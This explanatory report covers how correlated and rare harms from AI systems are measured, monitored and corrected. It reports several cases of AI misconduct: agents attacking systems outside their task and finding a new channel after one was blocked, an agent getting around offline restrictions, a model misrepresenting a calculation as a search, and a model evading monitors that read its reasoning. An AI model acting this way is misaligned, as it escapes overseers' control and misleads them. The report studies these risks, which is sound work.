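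The agents were also running without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that a product's standard instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. This is encouraging, but when behaviour spreads between agents, reducing the number that start an attack by a factor of 100 may not reduce the number that end up involved by as much. The effect depends largely on whether the same instructions also stop agents from joining an attack already under way.

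### Errors that different developers' models share

Buying models from several companies instead of one protects a hospital or bank less than one might expect, because developers train their models on much of the same public text, use similar designs, and adjust the models towards similar ideas of a helpful answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In the first, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more often when they came from the same developer or were more accurate.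 In the first collection, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models were more similar.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and students who have never met often choose the same one. Better models may also agree more on their mistakes because they miss only the hardest questions. So these results show that errors overlap, but not how much of the overlap comes from shared training data. Multiple-choice tests also provide little direct evidence about severe harm.

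Forecasts avoid the problem of tempting options. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. If the three models are about equally accurate, averaging their forecasts would leave

$$\frac{1 + 2 \times 0.77}{3} \approx 85\%$$

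of the variance of a single model's error, compared with 33% if the errors were independent. By this measure, consulting three companies' models is only slightly better than consulting one.

But the 0.77 exaggerates how much the models' flaws overlap, because Spiro defined an error as the difference between the forecast and what happened. Two forecasters who correctly gave a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads would have perfectly correlated errors, though neither would be flawed. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared flaw. The models are now old, however. Spiro found no clear sign that the bias had spread to human forecasters on the website that supplied the questions, but the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he observed.

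### Algorithmic monoculture

Farmers who all plant the same crop can lose everything to one disease. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for the similar situation where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They showed that this shared reliance can make decisions worse even if no disaster happens.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If each makes its own ranking, the second firm often gets its own first choice, which may be an excellent candidate whom the other firm underrated.

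Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to a firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. If errors follow a standard statistical model, in which rankings become less likely the more pairs they put in the wrong order, a firm can expect to hire someone worth:

| | Other firm makes its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
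|---|---|---|
| Firm makes its own ranking | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, but if both use it, both do worse than if neither had. The loss here is only about 0.5%, and a much more accurate algorithm would eliminate it. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such a loss is possible under fairly general conditions, but their proof doesn't show that it is common or large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the greatest possible loss in a different model of hiring and concluded that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model.

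Monoculture can also lead every employer to reject the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3% would have got no interviews. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable and rightly rejected. In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from.

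Failing to get a job is rarely a severe harm, but the same pattern would be more dangerous in medicine. A patient who asks for a second opinion may get the same opinion if both doctors consult the same model.

### Better models in a simulated market

Correlation can do more damage when each system's action changes the situation the others face. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* by giving seven AI models 64 trading scenarios and measuring the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and true value did not explain. This part was more strongly correlated among more capable models. Averaging over any number of models would still leave about half of a single model's variance in this part, because the correlated component doesn't cancel out.

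Whether two models came from the same developer made no clear difference. Seven models are too few to detect the small effect that Kim and colleagues found, so this result doesn't contradict theirs. The link with capability is also less certain than it appears, because seven models form only 21 pairs and each model is in six of them.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in a single asset whose true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. As copies of a language model replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely, because the copies acted alike and were right. In another version, every AI trader saw eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. When all the traders were AIs, the average pricing error was then five to seven times as large as with random traders.

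This shows that a helpful correlation can become harmful when AI traders receive the same false information, but it doesn't show that better models make markets riskier. The false comments told the AI traders to use a lower estimate, so the test partly measured whether they followed instructions. The random traders couldn't be misled because they ignored all information, while human traders might have believed the comments too. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this experiment, traded in the right direction least often, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

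### What reduces correlation

Developers and their customers can use a variety of models if they can find ones that really differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They compressed pairs of models' answers together, as in a zip file, because texts with similar patterns take up less space that way. After adjusting for the characters each model used, they compared the results with how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests.

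Tieman and Markou found that pairs of models that wrote less alike shared fewer failures on all ten tests, after allowing for the models' ability and for similarity in what their answers meant. The link was weak (average rank correlation −0.22, 95% interval −0.31 to −0.12), but the excess of shared failures over chance was about half as large among the least similar pairs as among the most similar. They only observed pairs of existing models. No one has yet tested whether a system built from dissimilar models fails less often.

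A developer could also train several models of its own, as in the earlier example of ten models with independent faults. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyzes when this helps if all the models learn from the same data. If an error depends on random choices made during training, repeating the training can produce models that don't share it. If the data are missing a kind of case, every model may fail on it. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a condition that changes what a safe answer is. A random sample of 10,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody with the condition, and training ten models on such a sample won't fix the gap. With 70,000 people, the chance falls below 0.1%.

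Using a variety of models can also raise the average risk. If replacing the best model with ten different ones raised it from 1 to 1.5 per million, the developer in the running example would cause 50 extra cases a year to make its worst disasters smaller. Kim and colleagues found a similar tension in their hiring simulation, where firms did best with the newest models even though these shared more errors than models picked at random.

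Staggering updates can limit the number of people a faulty update affects, though it doesn't make a faulty update less likely. If the developer of the shared-failure system sent its update to 1% of users first and noticed the fault before sending it to the rest, the update would harm 1,000 people instead of 100,000. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases for this kind of file after its 2024 failure. There seems to be no good estimate of how many failures staged releases prevent, but the case for them is strong when faults appear quickly. They would not have prevented the San Francisco stoppage, because the rule that made cars request help had caused no comparable trouble until the lights went out.

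When agents influence one another, the obvious remedy is to limit their communication. Suppose each agent that misbehaves leads $R$ others to do the same, on average. If $R$ is below 1, one initial case leads on average to $1/(1-R)$ cases in total. If $R$ is above 1, the behaviour can spread until few agents are left to join. Cutting $R$ from 1.5 to 0.75 would turn a possible mass outbreak into an average of four cases, so even an imperfect barrier could help a great deal. But a message board makes $R$ hard to control because many agents can read the same message.

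In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI restricted the agents' first communication channel on 5 and 6 July, but on 8 July they found another way to leave messages in the same service. The company now plans several independent layers of protection, so that getting past one is not enough, but it hasn't yet shown that they work against agents this capable. It also has a commercial reason to let agents communicate to some extent, since it trains its models to divide large tasks among several agents.

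### Repairing every copy at once

A shared system is easier to repair than several different ones, because its developer can apply one fix to every copy. Waymo began sending out a correction nine days after its cars hit the towed pickup, and the whole fleet had it by 12 January 2024. Nobody could have retrained every human driver in Phoenix in a month. If one flaw caused half of the 100 yearly cases in the running example, fixing it would prevent 50 cases a year. With ten different models, the developer would have to look for the flaw in each and might have to fix it ten times.

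When harm occurs a few cases at a time, this advantage may well outweigh the danger of a shared flaw, because the developer can use what it learns from early victims to protect everyone else. The advantage is much smaller when the flaw harms 100,000 people within hours. A repair is also another update sent to everyone, and it may not work, as Waymo found with freeway construction zones.

The copies also have to be able to receive the repair. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but many computers that had already crashed couldn't start up properly to download the corrected version, so technicians had to fix them by hand.

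## What monitoring after release can detect

A developer can repair every copy of a system at once, but only after someone notices that it causes harm. Testing before release often misses rare harm because it covers too few cases. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) imagine that one prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts from real users would contain about a hundred.

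A test can also include a dangerous prompt and still miss the danger, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five freely available models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers instead sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Sampling more answers also changed which of two models looked safer.

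### The rule of three

Suppose $n$ people use a system for a year and it severely harms none of them. If each person's risk is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

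For small risks, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so the 95% upper bound is $p \approx 3/n$. Doctors call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have done an operation more than 30 times without a disaster.

To show that a risk is below one in a million per year, a developer needs 3 million user-years without a case. No clinical trial of a chatbot has come close to that much use, but a product with 100 million users accumulates it in eleven days.

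Those eleven days would be too short to reveal a harm that takes months to develop, such as a delusion that grows over hundreds of conversations. The absence of reports is also informative only if someone was looking for the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of any report of zero events to ask how thorough the search was, how many patients it covered and for how long. If monitoring finds only one case in ten, 3 million user-years without a reported case bound the risk at ten per million instead of one.

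An upper bound is also a poor estimate. After a trial of 10,000 people with no cases of harm, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which for 100 million users would mean 30,000 cases a year. A developer that used this number in a cost-benefit calculation would probably reject a safe product. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should combine the trial result with whatever else they know about the risk, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". That works well for a new drug that closely resembles old ones, but less is known about a new kind of AI system, so the estimate will depend largely on the developer's prior opinion.

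### Forecasting failures that have not happened

Developers can learn more from a clean test if they measure how close the system came to failing. In 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* introduced a method for doing this. For each test query, the researchers estimate the probability $p$ that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour, which may be tiny but is rarely zero. They convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the share $S$ of queries scoring above $\psi$ should follow a simple pattern among the highest scores:

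$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

This is a straight line, so the researchers fit it to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The score that only one query in $n$ exceeds is then $-(\ln n + b)/a$.

Suppose the worst query in 100 produces a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, and the worst in 1,000 does so 1% of the time. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. If the line stays straight, it falls by the same factor for every further tenfold increase in queries. A developer who has tested only 1,000 queries would then forecast about 5% for the worst query in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

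The researchers tried this on queries that asked Claude models about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but much better than knowing only that nothing has gone wrong yet. To save computing time, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one particular answer or keyword, which can miss other harmful answers.

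The method assumes that real queries resemble the test queries and that the line stays straight. The researchers checked it for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, far short of the billions of queries a popular chatbot receives. Schwarzer and Niekum applied it to toxic prompts from real users, forecasting the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

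The main problem is kinds of query that are too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use. The line fitted to the test results doesn't account for them, and fitting it differently won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the line predicts its worst failures. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60 without making the models riskier. The largest model they trained this way had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the training would work for a leading chatbot.

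OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test meant to resemble real use. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write another. A third model then looks for misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports results from about 1.3 million conversations. Half of the predicted rates were within a factor of 1.5 of the rates after release. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the true figure was 35.2.

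Overall, the predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming it would misbehave as often as its predecessor. They were better than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. But OpenAI says it can't expect to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT handled 18 billion messages a week in 2025, so a behaviour at that limit would have occurred 90,000 times a week.

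### Telling an excess from the baseline

All these methods predict bad answers. Measuring harm requires counting the people harmed, most of whom would have suffered the same harm without the system.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 people a year suffer the harm from other causes, which is close to the world's suicide rate. Among 100 million users, there would be about 10,000 cases a year without the system and 10,100 with it. If the cases are independent, the yearly total varies by chance with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$, so the 100 extra cases are the size of an ordinary fluctuation. An analyst who accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm would detect the excess only about a quarter of the time.

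With $N$ users, a baseline rate $r_0$ and an attributable rate $r_a$, the size of the excess in standard deviations is roughly

$$\frac{N r_a}{\sqrt{N r_0}} = r_a\sqrt{\frac{N}{r_0}}$$

The excess would rise from one standard deviation to three with nine times as many users or a baseline nine times lower. At the earlier baseline of 10 per million, the same 100 cases would be a little over three standard deviations.

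But this assumes the analyst knows the baseline exactly. An error of 1% in a baseline of 10,000 is also 100 cases, and adding users doesn't reduce it. Suicide rates can easily change by more than 1% from one year to the next, and nobody has measured the rate that ChatGPT's users would have without it.

A comparison group helps because a recession or a cold winter affects both groups. The analyst could compare users with similar non-users, or users of one version with users of another. But lonely people may choose to use a chatbot more, so the chatbot may not be the cause of a difference between the groups. Assigning versions at random, as in the staggered rollout proposed earlier for ChatGPT, solves that problem, but the groups can still differ by chance. If a random half of 100 million people used the system for a year, they would have about 5,050 cases against 5,000 in the other half, a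 difference of only half a standard deviation.

Narrowing the definition of a case can help much more. Doctors noticed the clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine partly because they appeared in an unusual part of the body within two weeks of a dose, when few people would have had such clots anyway. Suppose that all 100 attributable cases followed a night-long conversation with the chatbot, and that only 1 in 100 of the other cases did. The analyst would then find 200 such cases where 100 were expected, an excess of ten standard deviations. But it is hard to choose the definition before looking at the data, and to show that the night-long conversation wasn't a symptom of a crisis that had already begun.

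Case review can suggest such a definition. Clinicians read the conversations before each death and judge whether the chatbot encouraged a delusion or discouraged the person from seeking help. These logs are much more detailed than anything a doctor has about a patient's reaction to a vaccine. The reviewers also need logs from similar people who came to no harm. Finding that the chatbot encouraged a delusion in 40% of the harmed users' logs would be alarming if the figure for the others was 10%, but uninformative if it was also 40%.

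Researchers can use linked health records to find cases that nobody has reported, and to search for them equally thoroughly in every group. These records are the obvious source for a study of chatbots, but somebody would have to join them to OpenAI's chat records, because a hospital doesn't usually know what its patients type at home and OpenAI doesn't know who has been admitted to hospital.

### Borrowing from drug safety

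Drug regulators rely first on spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and manufacturers send when they suspect a drug has caused harm. Such reports gave the first warning about RotaShield after its release. They are cheap to collect, cover everyone who takes the drug and can reveal a harm that nobody thought to look for.

Most cases are never reported to a regulator. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. At that rate, the 100 attributable cases in the running example would produce six reports. Six extra reports might be enough to start an investigation if they described a very unusual kind of clot, but not if they described suicides and were mixed in with 600 reports of suicides that would have happened anyway.

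The share of reactions that people report also changes, for example after a news story. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises companies not to calculate how common a reaction is from spontaneous reports. The guidance advises applying the rule of three to their trials instead, even though this can make a reaction that never appeared in a trial look more common than it is.

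Even without knowing how many doses doctors have given, analysts can compare the reports about one vaccine with those about others. If clots make up 2% of the reports about one vaccine and 0.5% of those about all the others, the first may be causing clots. Doing the same for chatbots would require one place that collects reports about all of them.

In active surveillance, investigators search the records of a defined population on a schedule instead of waiting for reports, so they know how many people received the product and find cases that nobody suspected. In the United States, the CDC has done this for vaccines since 1990 through the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project with a group of healthcare organisations. Its investigators found that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox caused about one more fever-related seizure per 2,300 doses than giving the chickenpox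 vaccine separately. These seizures are common in small children, so spontaneous reports alone would probably not have established the difference.

Looking at the data every week creates a statistical problem. If an analyst applies an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate to a growing set of data, and repeats it 50 times, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 32%. Sequential tests avoid this by setting a threshold that allows for every look. The simplest comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who developed it during the Second World War. Let $\mu$ be the number of cases expected so far at the baseline rate and $c$ the number observed. To look for an $R$-fold increase, the analyst calculates

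$$L = R^{\,c}\,e^{-(R-1)\mu}$$

which is how many times more likely the data are if the rate has risen $R$-fold than if it hasn't risen at all. If there is no increase, the chance that $L$ ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the analyst checks.

With the narrow definition above, where cases rise from 100 to 200 a year, $L$ would typically reach 20 after about four weeks. With the broad definition, where they rise from 10,000 to 10,100, this would take about six years. The developer would have replaced the chatbot many times by then, so the analyst would be averaging over a series of different products.

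### Reading users' conversations

Chatbot developers have an advantage over vaccine makers because they can observe every use of their product. An automated reviewer can check millions of conversations for signs of a crisis or bad answers, as OpenAI did to estimate distress among ChatGPT users. It can detect a change in the model's behaviour within days, long before any death certificate is issued. But the false alarms that make it hard to screen for a rare trait also inflate the measured rate of a rare behaviour, and developers can't tell from the end of a conversation whether the person later went to hospital.

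It is also hard to know what caused a change. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than when a new model replaced it. Some of that variation probably came from changes OpenAI made to the model's standing instructions.

Users can report harm, for instance by flagging an answer. This works best for offensive or obviously wrong answers. A man who believes a chatbot has revealed a conspiracy to him is unlikely to report its answers as wrong, and a patient whose insurer has relied on faulty software may not know that AI was involved.

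**Privacy.** People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a doctor, and under monitoring a company's software reads them. Stored conversations can leak, and a court can order a company to hand them over. Monitoring, like sorting users by risk, can also lead people to hide a crisis, which leaves the developer without evidence of it.

How many users' conversations a developer needs to read depends on the purpose. To estimate a rate $p$ to within 10%, it needs a random sample of about $384/p$ users. For a sign of distress that appears in 0.15% of users, that is 256,000 people, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. For something that affects one in a million, it is 384 million, so to measure the rarest harms, a developer would have to read nearly everyone's conversations. It would also have to do this to help particular people in danger.

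Privacy protections leave gaps in what monitoring can detect. For its simulations of ChatGPT, OpenAI removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't save to the user's history. People may well choose a Temporary Chat to discuss something they are ashamed of, so the excluded conversations could be more troubled than the rest.

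Outside researchers usually can't see private conversations. OpenAI tested whether they could use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, instead. It had five of its models write new answers in about 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough for outsiders to check a company's claims about common misbehaviour, with almost no further loss of privacy.

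### Incident databases

Outsiders lack access to conversations and health records, so they depend heavily on the news. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers help compile, listed about 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The OECD runs a larger monitor that gathers news reports automatically.

Abraham and colleagues checked such a database against official records in the one area where they had them, driverless cars. California requires companies testing these cars to report every collision within ten days and to disclose their mileage every year. The incident database recorded at most four driverless-car incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The monthly counts were barely correlated ($r = 0.12$), and allowing for reporting delays hardly improved the correlation. The researchers then used each source to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The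 two classifications matched in 15% of months, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

The number of incidents in the database stayed flat between late 2020 and late 2024. Abraham and colleagues divided this number by the miles driven and found that the rate fell. They conclude that growth in driving, rather than worsening safety, explains the incidents. This is plausible, but the fall was not statistically significant ($p = 0.27$). They also argue that experts can recover the true phases by reading the individual reports. Their own reading identified the arrival and departure of Cruise, a rival of Waymo, in California. But they presumably already knew that history, so this is weak evidence that experts could do the same for an unfamiliar technology.

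The problem is worse for chatbots, because no state collects the equivalent of a collision report. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches for 2025, but only three remained after they removed duplicates and articles about the general problem. In the AI Incident Database, the apparent number of harmful conversations rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,000 and 110,000 in 2025, almost entirely because of two entries about large numbers of people, one based on OpenAI's own statistics. Both counts are far below the millions of bad responses that Mengesha and colleagues had estimated from usage data. A trend taken directly from either database would therefore reflect what journalists wrote about rather than the risk.

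### Duties to monitor and report

Laws could produce better data by requiring companies to collect and share it. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, to monitor how those systems perform in use. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 days if someone has died. These duties will have little effect for some time. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety laws already cover.

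A general chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system in this sense, but the most capable models behind chatbots fall under Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Since August 2025, their developers have had to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither the Act nor its code of practice specifies how to analyse the data, and that nobody has to combine or publish the reports. A deeper problem is that a harm visible only as an excess over the baseline may never produce a reportable incident under Article 73, which requires a report only once the provider has found a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If only 100 of 10,100 cases are due to the system, as in the example above, each case has about a 1% chance of being one of them, so a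 provider could decide in good faith that none qualified.

American state laws on advanced AI mainly cover disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty, with a 72-hour deadline, from 1 January 2027. Both are limited to catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. California's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a chatbot that killed two people a week, about 100 a year, would not meet it.

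Another California law, SB 243, more directly addresses the harms that families have sued over. As enacted in 2025, it requires operators of companion chatbots to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to a crisis service. That total will grow with the number of users and the developer's caution. Needless referrals, like those ChatGPT gave in reply to questions about ADHD, would make it look worse. California's rules for testing driverless cars are more useful because they require companies to report both collisions and miles driven. A comparable rule for chatbots would require companies to report hours of use by age group, along with any deaths and hospital admissions they learn of, whether or not they accept blame.

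### What a quiet decade proves

A developer would learn little about shared failures even from perfect records. The shared-failure system described earlier has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of harming 100,000 people at once, and otherwise harms nobody. The chance that it harms nobody in ten years is $0.999^{10}$, or 99%.

If 100 million users go ten years without harm, the rule of three seems to put the risk below 3 in a billion, because it counts a billion user-years. The true risk is one in a million, more than 300 times higher. The rule gives the wrong answer because it treats every user as a separate trial. When one fault affects many users together, each year is only one trial, and ten years without harm rule out only a yearly probability above about 26%. The developer would need 3,000 years without harm to show that the probability was below 1 in 1,000.

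Suppose the developer initially thinks the yearly chance of a shared failure is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without one is 99.0% at the lower rate and 90.4% at the higher rate. Ten years without a shared failure would therefore reduce the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 48%.

Near misses can provide far more evidence. Suppose that for every disaster there are on average 100 smaller failures with the same cause, such as a faulty update that the developer catches after it has reached a few thousand people. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000, the developer should expect about one near miss in ten years and has a 37% chance of seeing none. If the chance is 1 in 100, it should expect about ten, and seeing none would be almost impossible. A decade without near misses would be very good evidence that the yearly chance is 1 in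 1,000 rather than 1 in 100.

The ratio of 100 is a guess, and some disasters have no smaller versions. Detecting a near miss also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI failed to act on the warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face.

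## Whether harm can be stopped in time

A harm that monitoring has detected keeps injuring people until someone stops it. The number injured in the meantime is roughly

$$\text{exposure} \times \text{rate of harm} \times (\text{detection delay} + \text{time to act})$$

The detection delay runs from the first harm to the decision to act on it, and the time to act runs from that decision until the system stops causing the harm. Suppose a defect in a chatbot severely harms 1 in 10,000 users a week, and the developer stops the harm two weeks after the first case. The defect would harm 200 people if the chatbot had 1 million users, and 20,000 if it had 100 million.

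That difference is the main argument for staged release, but it assumes that the developer takes equally long at both sizes. A larger user base also reveals a defect sooner. If the developer recognises the problem at the hundredth case and then takes a day to withdraw the chatbot, staging saves far fewer people:

| | 1 million users | 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per week | 100 | 10,000 |
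| Cases if the developer stops the harm after two weeks | 200 | 20,000 |
| Cases if it stops the harm a day after the hundredth case | about 114 | about 1,530 |

At 100 million users the hundredth case comes after about 100 minutes, so nearly all the harm happens during the day it takes to act. Staging therefore helps most when the delay comes from something more users wouldn't speed up, such as an argument about what to do. Such delays can last longer than it takes to detect the problem. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training got around the restrictions meant to keep it offline. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours.

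Staging also delays access. If the chatbot is worth $50 a year to each user, less the usual $10 of risk, keeping it from 99 million people for two weeks costs about $150 million. If the defect exists, waiting prevents 19,800 severe cases, or $198 billion of harm at $10 million each. The wait is worthwhile if the chance of such a defect exceeds about 1 in 1,300.

A developer can also release particular functions in stages. OpenAI, for example, planned to give a group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber features before other defenders got it.

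### Harms that a small stage misses

**Late harm.** Suppose a delusion takes three months of conversations with a chatbot to become dangerous. The developer releases the chatbot to 1 million users, expands to 10 million after two weeks, and expands to 100 million two weeks later. The first cases appear in week 13, when the 100 million have had access for nine weeks. Withdrawing the chatbot may still help people whose delusions are at an early stage, but it would come too late to prevent any harm that past use has already made certain. To avoid this, the developer would have to give the first group access three months before everyone else.

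One million people using a system for two weeks amount to about 38,500 user-years. By the rule of three, seeing no cases of severe harm in that time rules out only risks above about 78 per million users per year, even if the developer would have noticed every case. A risk just below that limit would mean about 7,800 cases a year among 100 million users. At the running example's risk of one per million users per year, there is a 96% chance of seeing no cases during the stage.

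**Harm that occurs only at scale.** In the earlier hypothetical power cut, a fleet of 1,000 cars came almost to a standstill because the remote staff could keep only about 50 moving. A trial with 50 cars would have gone smoothly, however long it ran. To find the problem beforehand, the developer would have had to simulate a power cut with the full fleet or work out that its staff could not answer so many requests.

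### When correction can replace proof of safety

The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if no small set of a system's decisions matters much. Only the system's average behaviour matters, measured over a period much longer than the developer needs to collect new data and retrain it. When circumstances change, the system may behave badly for a while, but the developer retrains it before the losses become serious.

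Suppose the system makes $T$ decisions. Let $\rho$ be the most that any one decision can cost, and $k$ the number of decisions it makes before the developer can retrain it on the results of the first. Christiano's target is a total loss, compared with a system that has the right aims, of at most about

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

Because $\sqrt{T}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per decision shrinks. With $k = 1{,}000$, the bound is useless after a million decisions because it allows every decision to go as badly as possible. After 10 billion decisions, it allows an average loss of only 1% of the maximum. Mathematicians can prove bounds like this for simple kinds of learning but not for neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them.

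The important quantity is $\rho k$, the most damage the system could do before retraining takes effect. For a popular chatbot this can be large even when each decision can do little damage. At 18 billion messages a week, a two-week delay covers 36 billion messages. If each could do one cent of damage, $\rho k$ would be $360 million.

A developer rarely has to assume that every message will go as badly as possible. It can use the highest rate of harm that its evidence leaves open, $r_{\max}$. Let $N$ be the number of users, $D$ the detection delay, $A$ the time to act, and $H$ the number of severe cases the developer could justify even if the release turned out to be a mistake. Monitoring can stand in for proof of safety when

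$$N\,r_{\max}\,(D + A) \le H$$

The developer can also use this to decide how large each stage can be. Suppose 10,000 people have used the chatbot for four weeks without a case, so the risk is probably below 3 in 40,000 per week. If the developer could justify 15 cases and needs two weeks to stop a harm, it can admit 100,000 users. If they used it for four weeks without a case, the developer could admit 1 million, and each further stage without a case would allow another tenfold increase. The developer could reach 100 million users 16 weeks after the trial began without knowing the true rate.

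But $D$ has to be short in practice. In the earlier example, with 100 attributable cases a year among 10,000 others, an analyst would need about six years to detect them. About 600 people would have suffered the harm by then, even though each stage had shown no sign of a problem. The estimate of $r_{\max}$ also has to allow for correlated harms, because the earlier shared-failure system would almost certainly pass every stage in this schedule.

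The system must also be unable to prevent its own correction. Christiano's definition requires that AI systems can't corrupt the training process or seize control of resources before people respond. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, but thinks monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage for now. If he is right, correction still works, but developers can't assume it will work for later models.

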